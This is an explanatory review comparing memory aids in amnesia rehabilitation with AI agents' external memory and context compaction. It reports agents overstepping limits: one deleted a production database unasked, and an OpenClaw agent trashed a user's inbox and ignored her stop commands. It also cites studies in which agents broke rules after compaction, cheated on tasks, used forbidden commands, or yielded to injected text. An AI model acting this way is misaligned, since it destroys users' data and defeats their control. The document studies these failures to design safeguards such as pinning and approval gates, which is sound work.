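# Designing External Memory So That Deployed AI Agents Use What They Have Recorded

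## Amnesia, memory aids and how AI agents keep notes

An external memory aid is anything outside the head that stores information or reminds someone of it, such as a notebook, a calendar, an alarm or a pager. Rehabilitation researchers have spent about forty years teaching people with severe memory loss to use these aids. AI agents, which are language models that act over many steps through tools such as email, code or a database, now need them too. An agent that works for hours or weeks produces more history than the model can take in at once, so it has to keep notes outside the model. Both people and agents can have a correct note and still fail to use it.

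Kime, Lamb and Wilson, in *Comprehensive Program of External Cuing to Enhance Procedural Memory*, describe a 24-year-old woman who became densely amnesic after prolonged seizures that followed a car accident. Two weeks into a day treatment programme, she still could not find the toilet. Her therapists gave her a datebook containing her schedule, their names and a map of the building, and a watch that chimed every hour to remind her to check the datebook. Over the first 21 days, she checked it in response to 47.6% of the chimes, even with heavy prompting from staff and family. On her first test of remembering to carry out tasks, the examiner told her she could write notes, but she wrote none. She learned to check the datebook reliably after more than two months of daily practice.

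The agent's failure happened at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, posting as lifeof_jer in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, reported that a coding agent deleted the company's production database and its backups with a single call to the hosting provider. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model, and the deletion took nine seconds. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation quotes its admission, "I ran a destructive action without being asked." The confession is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model will write a fluent account of its own conduct whether or not it is accurate. It does show that the model could state the rules on request after breaking them.

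SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent began deleting a user's email after she had told it to wait for her approval. It also cites an October 2026 study in which agents went beyond what their users had authorised in 19.2% of runs. A lost or unused instruction is only one of many causes of overstepping. The likeness between the unopened datebook and the deleted database is so far an inference from how the two failures look.

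### What amnesia takes away and what it spares

Anterograde amnesia is a severe loss of the ability to form lasting new memories of facts and events after a brain injury or illness. According to *Rehabilitation in severe memory deficit* (Sousa, 2017), it affects declarative (or explicit) memory, the kind a person can consciously report, but not short-term or implicit memory. For example, Sousa's patient VJA, a 57-year-old farmer, could repeat five digits in order, but he scored 7 out of 50 for recalling a story straight after hearing it and 0 after a delay.

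Amnesia often leaves reasoning intact. The review *Disorders of memory* quotes Korsakoff, who wrote in 1889 that his patients could "reason about everything perfectly well" and play chess or cards, although they asked the same questions over and over.

Amnesic patients can still learn a good deal, as long as the learning does not depend on recollection. Glisky and Schacter (1988), in *Acquisition of Domain-Specific Knowledge in Patients with Organic Memory Disorders*, list skills that patients have learned at a normal or nearly normal rate, including reading mirror-reversed text and solving jigsaw puzzles, sometimes with no memory of having practised. Patients also show priming, in which one exposure to something makes it easier to produce later. After studying a list that included "chair", they were as likely as healthy people to complete the stem "cha" as "chair", even though they could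 not remember seeing the word.

Glisky and Schacter used these spared abilities to teach four head-injured patients to operate a microcomputer. The most severely amnesic patient spent more than 100 hours in training and never remembered having touched a computer, but still learned all the basic operations. The patients learned slowly, needing between 26 and 154 trials where healthy controls needed 10 to 28. They also could not name the right command when the wording of the instruction changed, and Glisky and Schacter called this kind of knowledge "hyperspecific".

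A notebook can hold the facts that a patient with amnesia forgets, but the patient has to remember to use it. In *An Assistive Device for Persons with Severe Amnesia*, Goldstein, Beers and colleagues (1998) assumed that patients would forget a device as readily as the information in it, so they trained patients to reach for the device and did not train them on its contents. Some patients never adopt memory aids. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia II* finds no evidence that Henry Molaison, the much-studied patient H.M., ever made or used written reminders, and suggests that he may have found them hard to write and later to understand.

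### Remembering to do something

Psychologists distinguish retrospective memory, which is recalling something when asked about it, from prospective memory, which is remembering to do something at the right later moment without being asked. A man whose prospective memory fails may be able to tell a visitor the time of his hospital appointment and still be in his pyjamas when the car arrives. Baldwin and Powell (2014), in *Google Calendar*, note that everyday functioning depends heavily on prospective memory, and that problems with it persist long after an injury.

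Healthy people also fail to keep notes. For *Everyday memory failures across adulthood*, researchers asked volunteers to log their memory lapses in a paper diary, and contacted each volunteer during the study with a reminder to keep doing so.

An intention can depend on a time or an event. Taking a pill at eight o'clock is time-based, and *The Development of a Pilot App Targeting Short-Term and Prospective Memory* used medication and meals as tasks of this type for people with dementia. Giving a colleague a message the next time you meet her is event-based. A clock alone can trigger a reminder for a time-based intention, but an event-based one needs somebody or something to notice that the event has happened. Baldwin and Powell met this problem with their patient JA, a brain-injured man who received text alerts for appointments and visits to the mosque but none for passing on messages to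 his wife. They remark that a prompt at a fixed time each day, asking him whether anything had come up, could have covered this. Because such a prompt follows the clock rather than the event, the message may arrive late.

A standing rule for an agent, such as "ask before deleting", has the form of an event-based intention with no end date. Its trigger, the later event that makes it relevant, is any step at which the agent is about to delete something, and such steps can't be scheduled in advance. Agent researchers have begun to borrow the term "prospective". *Memory That Looks Forward* (2026) proposes a "prospective" component for retrieving personal memories and cites TriggerBench, a benchmark of prospective memory in language models.

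### How an agent keeps information

A language model's most durable memory is its weights, the numbers set during training. They hold general knowledge and skill, but Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* that developers cannot update them rapidly. Everything specific to the current job has to reach the model through its context window, the text it can see at one time. Natangelo (2025) explains in *The Narrative Continuity Test* that each call to the model starts from scratch, so the surrounding software must resend the conversation every time. This software, called the harness, also runs the model's tools, manages its context and stores its files.

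When a long job outgrows the context window, the harness can drop the oldest turns or use compaction, which replaces older parts of the history with a short summary. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) illustrates how repeated compaction can lose an important instruction. An agent that handles 50 exchanges a day has accumulated 350 after a week, and they have gone through at least three rounds of summary. An instruction from the first day, such as never to call the production database directly, may survive the first round but be gone by the third, because it came up only once and summaries tend to keep what comes up often. This is a worked example, not a measurement, though Du says it mirrors reported failures in deployed assistants.

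The remedy Du recommends is a memory store: files or a database where the agent's notes persist outside the context window. Some stores consist of a few files that the harness loads when a task begins. Others hold far more than the window could, and the agent has to search them. Du writes the general arrangement as

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

where aₜ is the action at step t, π is the model, xₜ is the present input, Mₜ is the contents of the store, R is the operation that reads from it, and gₜ stands for the current goals. The formula makes one thing plain. A note that R does not return has no route from the store to the action, however accurate it may be.

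Much therefore depends on when R runs and what it looks for. Hu and colleagues describe systems that read from memory only once, at the start of a task. The opening request then determines which notes the model sees, so a note that becomes relevant at step 400 is available only if it was in that first batch. In systems that search repeatedly, the latest input often makes a poor query. Du observes that a user who asks "Why did that crash?" needs the crash log from two sessions ago, but a different record may resemble the question more closely.

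A memory system also needs a way to decide when to write and when to read. The harness can follow fixed rules, such as summarising after a set number of turns. It can instead give the model memory tools and let the model decide when to use them, or developers can train the model to manage its own store. A model with optional memory tools is rather like the patient with the datebook, since both can find the recorded information only if they look for it.

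### From record to action: six links

In Natangelo's example, a user mentions a food allergy in one session and, four sessions later, asks for help planning meals. Six steps must all succeed in order before the note about the allergy can affect the menu.

1. Record: the model or the harness writes the allergy down, correctly.
2. Survive: the note outlasts compaction, overwriting and the end of the session.
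3. Consult: something brings the note, or the page it is on, back into view.
4. Match: the model connects the old note with the present event, a request that says nothing about allergies.
5. Act: the menu actually leaves out the food.
6. Close the entry: once a task is finished, someone marks it as done so that it does not prompt a second time. An allergy stays open indefinitely, and a note to book a table for Friday should not.

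Asking the agent "What am I allergic to?" tests only the early links, because the question supplies the cue. Natangelo complains that in current systems the allergy may be stored but never come up unless the user mentions it again. He calls such memory "functionally inert".

Breaks at different links can produce the same visible mistake. *AMBER* (2026) compares two web-browsing agents, one whose memory only grows and another, MemAgent, that rewrites its memory as it goes. In three of the tasks it describes, MemAgent keeps repeating a command to clear a text field after the system has rejected that command. In one, it logs the rejected command as done, so the failure never enters the record. In another, it records the error at step 5, erases the entry at step 6 and repeats the command at step 12. In the third, it records the error at step 6 but issues the command again at step 7, and eight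 times in all before it finishes. A better summary would have helped in the second case but would probably not have prevented the first repeat in the third. *AMBER* uses these cases to show its own design at its best, so they are weak evidence of how often each break occurs.

Memory aids support different parts of the chain. Baldwin and Powell call paper aids passive because the patient has to remember to check them. Gopi, Wilding and Madan (2022), in *Memory rehabilitation*, review aids that remind the patient, including NeuroPage, which sends reminders to a pager, and a home system whose sensors detect whether the resident has already done a task before reminding them. Four of the five people who tried the home system found it helpful. In AI agents, pinning keeps chosen text out of compaction so that it always stays in the model's context. An approval gate is a point where the harness stops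 and waits for a person's consent.

| Aid | User | Links it supports | What the user must still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook, calendar or list | Patient | Survive, once someone has recorded the entry | Open it, spot the entry that applies, act |
| Hourly chime | Patient | Consult | Spot the entry that applies, act |
| Pager or timed text alert | Patient | Consult and match, for time-based tasks | Act |
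| Label or object placed where the task happens | Patient | Consult and match | Act |
| Home sensors with reminders | Patient | Consult, match and close | Act |
| Memory file loaded at the start | Agent | Survive, and consult once | Match it to later events, act |
| Search over a store | Agent | Survive, and match if the query is a good one | Decide to search, act |
| Pinned rule | Agent | Survive and consult, at every step | Match, act |
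| Approval gate | Agent | Match and act, for the actions it covers | Wait for the answer |

The rows for agents follow from how each mechanism works. They are not results from a comparison with patients.

### Where patients and agents differ

Patients with amnesia can still learn habits. The woman with the datebook had no memory of taking her earlier tests, yet by the last one she was making notes unprompted and checking them often. A deployed model's weights usually stay fixed, so even a thousand useful look-ups don't make it more likely to check its notes the next time, unless a developer trains it to. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes the usual substitute, in which the agent stores experience from its own runs in external memory and reuses it later. The habit of consulting the notes then has to be recorded in the notes themselves, where the agent will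 find it only if it already consults them.

A harness can put a page in front of the model at every step, but a clinician can't do that with a patient, who has to accept an aid first. Kime and colleagues' patient resisted the chime and found it embarrassing to carry the datebook in public, and JA refused diaries, calendars and sticky notes because he thought people would think less of him. Gopi and colleagues add that patients must be aware of their memory problem before they will bother with an aid. These obstacles don't arise with a model, which has no say in what the harness loads. However, loading a page doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. Du cites evidence that models recall information from the middle of a long context less reliably than information at either end, and warns that each added note leaves less of the model's attention for the rest.

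Agents are also much easier to experiment on. Clinical studies in this field are small. Kime and colleagues report on one patient, Baldwin and Powell on one, and Goldstein and colleagues on five. Baldwin and Powell decided against withdrawing JA's alerts to see whether the forgetting came back, because it might be unethical to take away help that worked. Sousa did not repeat VJA's original tests, because too little time had passed to rule out a learning effect. Researchers can copy an agent and run it hundreds of times from the same starting point, with and without a note, and a model with fixed weights does not improve through practice. The clinical evidence has the advantage of coming from real people in their own homes over months.

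Many patients with amnesia also have trouble with attention or planning, which can determine whether an aid works. Baldwin and Powell describe an earlier trial of text alerts with five brain-injured people. The two with mild to moderate memory problems benefited. The other three, who had more severe memory problems and also executive difficulties (trouble planning and controlling their own actions), did not. VJA had planning deficits as well, and after a month of training with a calendar and appointment book, he still needed his wife to remind him of his activities. When a patient like this ignores a notebook, amnesia may be only part of the reason, so we should not treat every such case as a model of an agent, whose weaknesses may be quite different.

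### Earlier comparisons

People began comparing language models to amnesic people soon after ChatGPT's release. In *Memento and Large Language Models*, Boaz Barak (2023) likened them to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and leaves himself notes, photographs and tattoos. Barak used the comparison to explain what these systems are like. *You Exist In The Long Context* also uses it this way, telling general readers that early models had "a bizarre form of amnesia" to explain what larger context windows changed.

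Others have used the analogy to argue for a new kind of model. Behrouz and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, compare a language model to a patient who keeps old memories but otherwise experiences only the immediate present. They then design a system that keeps learning, inspired by how the brain consolidates memories. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) extends the idea to the consolidation that happens in people during sleep and rest. Both papers aim to repair the deficit. In the terms Gopi and colleagues use for patients, this approach is restorative, while notebooks and memory stores are compensatory because they try to reduce the harm the deficit does without repairing it.

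A third group borrows from the study of human memory more broadly. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026) maps kinds of model memory onto the neocortex, the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex. Natangelo, a physician, draws on the observation in clinical neuropsychology that a patient can do well on separate tests and still not function as a whole, and argues for assessing AI systems accordingly. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) start from the memory aids that healthy people use. They say a shopping list turns a hard problem of recall into an easier one of recognition, without enlarging anyone's memory, and they see agent memory as doing the same for a model. *Learning to Remember* (2026) is more guarded. It treats concepts from human memory as a vocabulary for designers, lists the risk of over-analogy beside each one, and says they are not evidence that a model's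 memory works as a person's does.

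## Recording a fact and keeping it through summarisation

A note can change what someone does only if it is written down and lasts until it is needed. Clinicians have worked mostly on getting notes written, since notes in a paper notebook stay as written. Agents have both problems, because the harness regularly replaces their history with a summary, which can omit the note.

### How a memory book is laid out

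A memory book keeps different kinds of information in separate sections. Bergquist, in *Evidenced-Based Interventions for Impairments of Memory*, a course for rehabilitation clinicians, lists seven possible sections: things to do, a memory log, a daily schedule, homework, history and background, handouts, and contacts. The schedule holds the day's appointments, and the log records what the person has done. People with severe impairment start with a single orientation page with their name, age, phone number, present location and injury. Clinicians add answers to questions the patient keeps asking, and train the patient to look at the page instead of asking again.

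The sections need different upkeep. Bergquist recommends setting a fixed time to remove and file old log sheets, add new ones and copy in upcoming events from the calendar. This clears the log regularly but leaves the contacts and background in place.

An agent's history usually has no such divisions. The same conversation contains thousands of lines of tool output, the user's request and the rule about deleting files, and compaction shortens all of it together. The obvious feature to borrow from the memory book is a separate section for rules. This is an inference from the two designs, although some of the agent experiments below test a similar idea.

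### Why patients don't make entries

To make an entry, a patient has to notice that something is worth writing down and then write it. Bergquist's course trains this directly by asking patients to complete the sentence "You should write in the Memory Log when". But its four-point progress scale combines recording with retrieving, so a patient who needs a little help only with writing gets the same score as one who needs a little help only with reading.

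Moving the notebook to a phone doesn't solve the problem of people failing to record things. Jamieson (2016), in *Investigating assistive technology to support memory for people with cognitive impairments*, held focus groups with 12 people, some with memory impairments after brain injury and some caregivers, about what stops people using phone reminders. Poor insight, low motivation and poor memory could all prevent someone from setting a reminder. Jamieson, O'Neill and colleagues, in *ForgetMeNot*, add apathy to the list and point out that a reminder app doesn't help someone who never enters anything, unless a caregiver enters reminders for them.

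ForgetMeNot is an app that prompts the user at intervals through the day to enter reminders. For a thesis, Jamieson tested it for four weeks with three people who had severe brain injuries and lived in a rehabilitation hospital. When the app gave six prompts a day, the patients set more reminders and completed more of their daily memory tasks than when they had the same app without prompts. The sample is small, and the reason for the improvement is unclear. Having a relevant reminder did not substantially increase success at the tasks, so the extra reminders may not account for all of the gain.

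Entries also have to be correct. For people who struggle with a calendar screen, Jamieson built ApplTree, an app that breaks reminder-setting into a series of small choices. In one study, 14 people with brain injuries set reminders more accurately with ApplTree than with a calendar-style interface, and they were no slower and needed no more guidance. *AppReminders* (Jamieson, McClelland and colleagues, 2023) reports a later pilot trial of ApplTree against Google Calendar in community treatment. The trial randomised 29 people, of whom 21 attended an intervention session. It was designed to test whether a larger trial would be feasible, so it can't settle which app works better.

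### What the harness should write automatically

Agents rarely save entries on their own either. Saha (2026), in *Delivery, Not Storage*, gave Claude Sonnet 5 a real feature to build in Apache Camel, a large open-source software project. In five runs, the memory tools worked, the store was empty or nearly empty, and the agent's instruction files mentioned memory 32 times. The agent saved at most one note per run.

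One remedy is to prompt the agent, much as ForgetMeNot prompts a patient. According to the *Compaction* page for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, OpenClaw automatically reminds the agent, just before compacting a conversation, to save important notes to memory files. The resemblance to ForgetMeNot is only an inference, and a result from three patients doesn't show whether the reminder works on a model. The agent still decides what counts as important.

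The harness could instead record everything, as OpenClaw does by keeping the full conversation on disk after compaction. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a complete copy helps. They saved the whole history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. On PaperBench, where agents try to replicate machine-learning papers, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well as they had without the file, while GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. A full transcript is worth keeping for investigators, but an agent won't search it unless it knows something is missing.

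It seems sensible to divide recording between the harness and the model according to how much judgement each record needs. The harness can copy the user's exact words, each approval or refusal and its time, and each tool call and its result without the model's help, because it receives them in a definite form. A guess about why a test keeps failing has to come from the model. Standing rules fall in between, because they arrive in the user's own words but are mixed in with requests.

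*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic recorder for these rules, which the paper calls side constraints. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each message from the user and copies any lasting constraint into a separate list, which the harness attaches to every later summary. The list caught more than 90% of the constraints in each of three kinds of conversation, while ordinary compaction kept 17% on average. When a model was asked to choose between two courses of action, it picked the one that respected the constraint about 54% of the time after ordinary compaction, which is close to chance, and 93% to 96% of the time with the list attached. Reading only the user's messages also keeps the recorder fast, and the slowest case took about 13 seconds for 100,000 tokens of conversation.

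### The OpenClaw inbox deletion

In the email case mentioned at the start, an OpenClaw agent deleted much of the inbox of Summer Yue, Director of Alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, in February 2026. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had been running the same workflow for weeks on a "toy inbox". When she moved to her real inbox, she asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to." In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), she wrote that the real inbox was so big that it triggered compaction: "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction".

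Her screenshot shows the agent working through the inbox with a series of commands, including one it labelled the "Nuclear option", which was to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its keep list. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and told it again in capitals at 6:03. The agent carried on, and she couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it and killed the processes. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails.

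The explanation is Yue's own, and she had doubts about part of it. Before the incident she had gone through the agent's files and removed every instruction she could find that told it to be proactive. She said afterwards that she might have missed one but didn't yet know. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, says instead that the agent ignored her rule. A better summary would not help an agent that ignores a rule it can see. Compaction can't explain why the agent didn't stop when told to, because Yue's stop messages were new. They may not have reached the model until its run of commands had ended.

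When Yue confronted the agent, it admitted violating her instruction and said it had now written a hard rule into its memory: "show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute." Her original instruction had existed only in the chat. The new rule is in a file, which compaction doesn't rewrite, but the harness still has to load that file.

Wang and colleagues recreated the case to see whether compaction alone could cause such deletions. They gave an open model, gpt-oss-120b, a simulated inbox with tools to list, read and delete emails, and told it not to act until the user said so. Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, they compacted it using OpenClaw's summarising prompt. They then sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before compaction, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them.

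The instruction survived in 25 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions (37%) where the summary had lost the instruction, and in 2 of the 25 (8%) where the summary had kept it. This makes Yue's explanation plausible, although it can't show what happened on her computer. When the researchers repeated the instruction straight after compaction, deletions fell to 13 sessions, so an agent can break a rule even when the rule is still in its context.

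### Measuring the loss

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) is the most detailed study of rules lost in compaction. It tests GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and four models from Chinese developers (Kimi-K2.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and GLM-5.1). All seven are weaker than the best models of December 2026.

Each test session begins with a rule, such as never sending email outside the company. After a long stretch of ordinary work, the agent receives a request for exactly what the rule forbids, along with everything needed to carry it out. The agent replies with a single tool call, and a program checks that call for the forbidden effect, for example by looking at the recipient's address. An agent that fails has granted a request it should have refused, whereas OpenClaw overstepped on its own initiative.

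Chen defines the decay as

Δ = v(M, [C(H); r]) − v(M, [H; r])

where M is the model, H is the history containing the rule, C(H) is the compacted history, r is the forbidden request, and v is the probability that the model breaks the rule. The model and the request are the same in both terms, so the difference measures what compaction did.

Chen ran nine tasks three times each on seven models under seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes. With the rule in full view, no model broke it. After a single compaction, the models broke it in 30% of episodes. The rate ranged from zero for GLM to 59% for DeepSeek and Kimi, with Gemini at 4% and Claude at 19%, though each model's figure is based on only 27 episodes.

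When Chen gave the models no rule, they took the forbidden action 47% of the time on average, which was more often than when they received the rule and their history was then compacted. DeepSeek was an exception. It took the forbidden action 59% of the time after compaction, but only 37% of the time when it had never received the rule. Chen attributes this to the summary, which presents the pending task as normal and leaves out the rule against it.

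To find out whether the missing rule was responsible, Chen had another language model read 405 compacted histories from five of the models. The rule had survived in 90 of them, and the agents broke it in none of those episodes. In the other 315 it had disappeared, and the agents broke it in 38%. Put together, the two figures give the overall rate:

(315/405) × 38% + (90/405) × 0% ≈ 30%

A designer can therefore either make rules more likely to survive or make the agent more cautious when it has no rule. Chen's data suggest that improving survival would be enough for this kind of request. Some of the 405 histories come from tests with an adversary, and other judges agreed with the first judge only part of the time. However, the difference between histories where the rule survived and those where it was missing remained when Chen took a majority vote of three judges.

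A smaller experiment gives better evidence that losing the rule causes violations. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule it could see, even in an uncompacted context of 5,900 tokens, so length alone did not cause the violations. When Chen gave it a summary with the rule deliberately removed, it broke the rule 60% of the time. Putting the rule back into the same summary reduced the violation rate to zero.

The 30% figure comes from harsh compaction. When the summary was limited to 300 words, 88% of rules survived and the violation rate was 7%. At 15 words, only 23% survived and the violation rate was 28%. Repeated compaction raised the violation rate further, to 78% by the fourth round.

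### Which rules disappear

Five of Chen's nine tasks involve soft rules, which are particular to one organisation: no email to outsiders, English only, no status reports by email, deploy only in one region, and spend no more than $100. The other four involve hard safety norms that models tend to follow anyway, such as not deleting a production database and not disclosing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised violations by 50 points for the soft rules and by 6 for the hard ones. The largest increase was 67 points, for the English-only rule, while the models never disclosed the social security number.

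The gap comes from training. A model trained to refuse to disclose the number doesn't need the rule in its context, but it hasn't learned from training that this company deploys only in us-west-2. A safety test made up of obviously dangerous requests would therefore miss most of the loss. Yue's instruction was vulnerable because deleting old email is a normal task for an assistant.

Where a rule is stored matters just as much. Chen delivered the same rule in four ways and then compacted the history. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule was a user's instruction, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool. They did not rise when the rule was in the system message, the developer's opening instructions, which the harness left intact. Saving a rule in a memory store protects the stored copy, but the model reads a copy in its context, and compaction can remove that copy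 if the harness loads it only once.

Chen also had three models summarise for one another, to test whether the problem lay with the model that writes the summary or the model that acts on it. The table shows the share of episodes in which the acting model broke a soft rule.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
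| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM had seemed to follow the rule best, but it broke the rule in about half of the episodes when another model wrote the summary. Its good record came largely from the summaries it wrote for itself. Chen concludes that the summariser causes the failure and the agent does not. That goes a little too far, because Claude broke the rule about a third as often as DeepSeek when both were given the same DeepSeek summaries. With 15 episodes in each cell, small differences mean little, but this one is large. A developer who switches to a cheaper model for summaries should still test whether its summaries keep the rules, because testing the acting model won't show whether they do.

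### Other experiments and real sessions

Salle and colleagues studied the same question with stronger models on longer tasks. Their agents had to rebuild existing command-line programs under three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, and the tenth omitted about two. Once a summary omits a rule, later summaries have nothing to copy it from. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73, even though the models were instructed to include constraints that should persist.

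This experiment confirms that rules are lost in compaction, but not that the loss affects behaviour. When agents cheated, they began before the first compaction, while all three rules were still in their context. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating could even cause the loss, since an agent in the middle of breaking a rule has little incentive to restate it.

They also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries kept 81% of these, losing only 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The researchers attribute this difference to the fact that an agent can recover a missing feature request from its own half-finished code, whereas an instruction like "don't touch the login page" leaves no trace in the files.

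The 81% survival rate and the 17% that Wang and colleagues found come from studies that measured different things. Wang and colleagues mostly put a single constraint at the top of a 100,000-token conversation, often one stitched together from separate sessions on similar topics, and used open models to summarise it. When they tested 126 constraints from real software projects, the best method kept only 29%. The 81% comes from real sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and covers every kind of instruction. For rules about what an agent must not do, a loss of about one in three per compaction is probably the better guide to current products, though 44 sessions are too few for a precise estimate.

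Wang and colleagues found that constraints survived compaction slightly more often, but still not reliably, when the user called them important, said they applied for the rest of the session, repeated them, or stated them shortly beforehand.

Ordinary facts disappear too, but their loss is easier to notice. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First Class Objects*, gave Claude 2,000 facts about drugs and compressed them to about a thirty-seventh of their length. When asked about 20 of the facts, Claude answered 40% correctly and said that it no longer had the other 60%. The questions revealed the loss, but people don't normally ask an agent whether it remembers a rule before it acts, so the agent doesn't report that the rule is missing. Summaries can also add permissions or prohibitions that nobody gave, as Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, found with small open models.

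### Pinning

Chen's remedy is to pin the rule. The harness copies it into a protected buffer, puts the exact wording back into the context after every compaction, and checks that it is still there. With pinning, the violation rate returned to zero for all seven models. The pinned text was about 47 tokens long, less than 0.5% of the 10,000 or more that a history usually contains when a product compacts it.

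A pinned rule could make an agent too cautious, so Chen also tested seven permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague or buying something under the spending limit. Agents with a pinned rule completed 99% of them, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the uncompacted history. Pinning the relevant rule among 15 irrelevant ones also did no harm, though a real company may have far more than 16 rules.

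Saha's second experiment shows that pinned text can survive many compactions. An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 received ten made-up facts, such as a code for a build freeze, and then audited files until its context had been compacted more than 100 times. Without a memory store, 106 of its 108 summaries contained none of the facts. The agent still produced all ten at the end, but only by searching the harness's saved session files with commands its instructions had forbidden. In a second run, the harness kept the facts in a store and reinserted all ten after each of 138 compactions, using about 240 tokens each time. The final summary contained none of them. The experiment ran each condition only once.

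The run with the store also shows that pinning protects only what someone has chosen to protect. Saha had stored the ten facts but not the audit plan, and the agent lost track of the plan and skipped two whole phases. Chen notes that pinning needs a rule that can be quoted, so it can't protect an expectation nobody has put into words. The separate list built by Wang and colleagues can automate some of the choosing, but it misses up to one constraint in ten. A pinned rule also stays until somebody removes it, so the harness must let users withdraw or change one.

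Someone who can place text in an agent's context can raise the chance that the agent will lose or disregard a rule. Pinning the rule reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In Chen's hardest test, agents broke a pinned rule 17% of the time, and 10% of the time when the harness labelled the rule as coming from the operator. A model can't reliably tell from text alone who has the authority to change a rule, so Chen calls for a trusted channel outside the conversation for such changes, but leaves its design as an open problem.

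### How current products protect rules

Compaction is now a routine part of long jobs, as *Slipstream* (2026) observes, so it matters what products protect by default. Several protect certain text from being lost in the summary. According to Chen, Microsoft's Agent Framework preserves system messages, and Saha reports that Claude Code rereads its main instruction files after each compaction. VelvetShark's *OpenClaw memory masterclass*, by one of OpenClaw's maintainers, advises users to put lasting rules in MEMORY.md and AGENTS.md because these files survive compaction, unlike instructions typed in the chat. This has the same effect as pinning the rules, as long as the harness reloads the files.

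Other protections depend on the summariser. OpenClaw's summarising prompt has a heading for constraints and preferences, while Anthropic's default prompt, as Wang and colleagues reproduce it, has only a general instruction to include whatever would help continue the task. The heading helped in their tests on agent and research sessions, where the same model kept about 14 percentage points more of the constraints with OpenClaw's prompt than with Anthropic's, but it did not help in long chats. OpenClaw's prompt was also in use when 75 of the 100 inbox summaries lost the user's instruction.

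In mid-February 2026, about a week before Yue's post, OpenClaw's documentation already described a reminder to save notes before compaction. It is not known whether the reminder ran in her session. OpenClaw's *Sessions and memory* page still tells users to enable it if the agent seems to have lost track after a compaction, and VelvetShark advises checking that it is on and has enough room to run.

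Some frameworks do very little to preserve a rule when they shorten an agent's history. Chen tested three by giving each a rule and letting its own memory component shorten the history, with 20 episodes for each combination of model and framework. DeepSeek then broke the rule in 65% of episodes with LangGraph's summarising memory, 95% with LangMem, and all of them with an AutoGen component that discards the oldest messages.

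A person can also check the summary. Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* describes a command in its agent that displays the latest summary word for word, so a user can see whether a rule is missing and restate it. This is harder when the model's provider does the compacting. According to OpenClaw's documentation, OpenAI's server-side compaction selects which messages to keep, may drop some of the user's messages, and returns part of the result encrypted. *Slipstream* proposes automating the check by comparing each summary with what the agent did.

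A rule that survives every compaction is still only text the model reads. VelvetShark warns that "Prompts aren't enforcement" and recommends adding permission gates and tool restrictions. If OpenClaw had needed Yue's approval for each delete command, it would have had to wait for her answer even if the summary had dropped her instruction.

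## Building the habit of consulting the notes

A pinned rule stays in front of the model, but most notes sit in a file or a notebook until someone opens it. People with amnesia need a notebook because they forget things, but they have to remember to look in it. *Partnering a Compensatory Application with Activity-Aware Prompting to Improve Use* (Schmitter-Edgecombe, Brown and colleagues, 2022) notes that "using the notebook is itself a memory exercise" and lists the usual ways round the problem. A relative can prompt the person, an alarm can go off at set times, or the person can link checking the notebook to a daily event, such as a meal. If checking never becomes automatic, the person forgets the notebook or the relative has to keep prompting.

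### Who uses memory aids

Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2003), in *Who makes good use of memory aids?*, interviewed 101 people with memory problems after a brain injury, along with their carers, to test a list of factors that Wilson and Watson had linked to the use of memory aids in 1996. Among the 94 people whose results were analysed, those who were younger, had better attention or had used more aids before the injury used aids more. These three factors and the time since the injury best predicted use.

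Calendars, wall charts and notebooks were the most common aids, and few people used electronic organisers. People who used more aids tended to live more independently.

A survey that looks at each person once can't show whether memory aids make people independent. Independence could just as easily lead people to use aids, because someone who lives alone and has a job has more appointments to write down and nobody else to keep track of them. A milder injury or better attention could also explain both, since either would probably make it easier to keep a diary and to live alone, and attention did predict the use of aids in this sample. To separate these explanations, researchers need to give an aid or training to some people and not to others.

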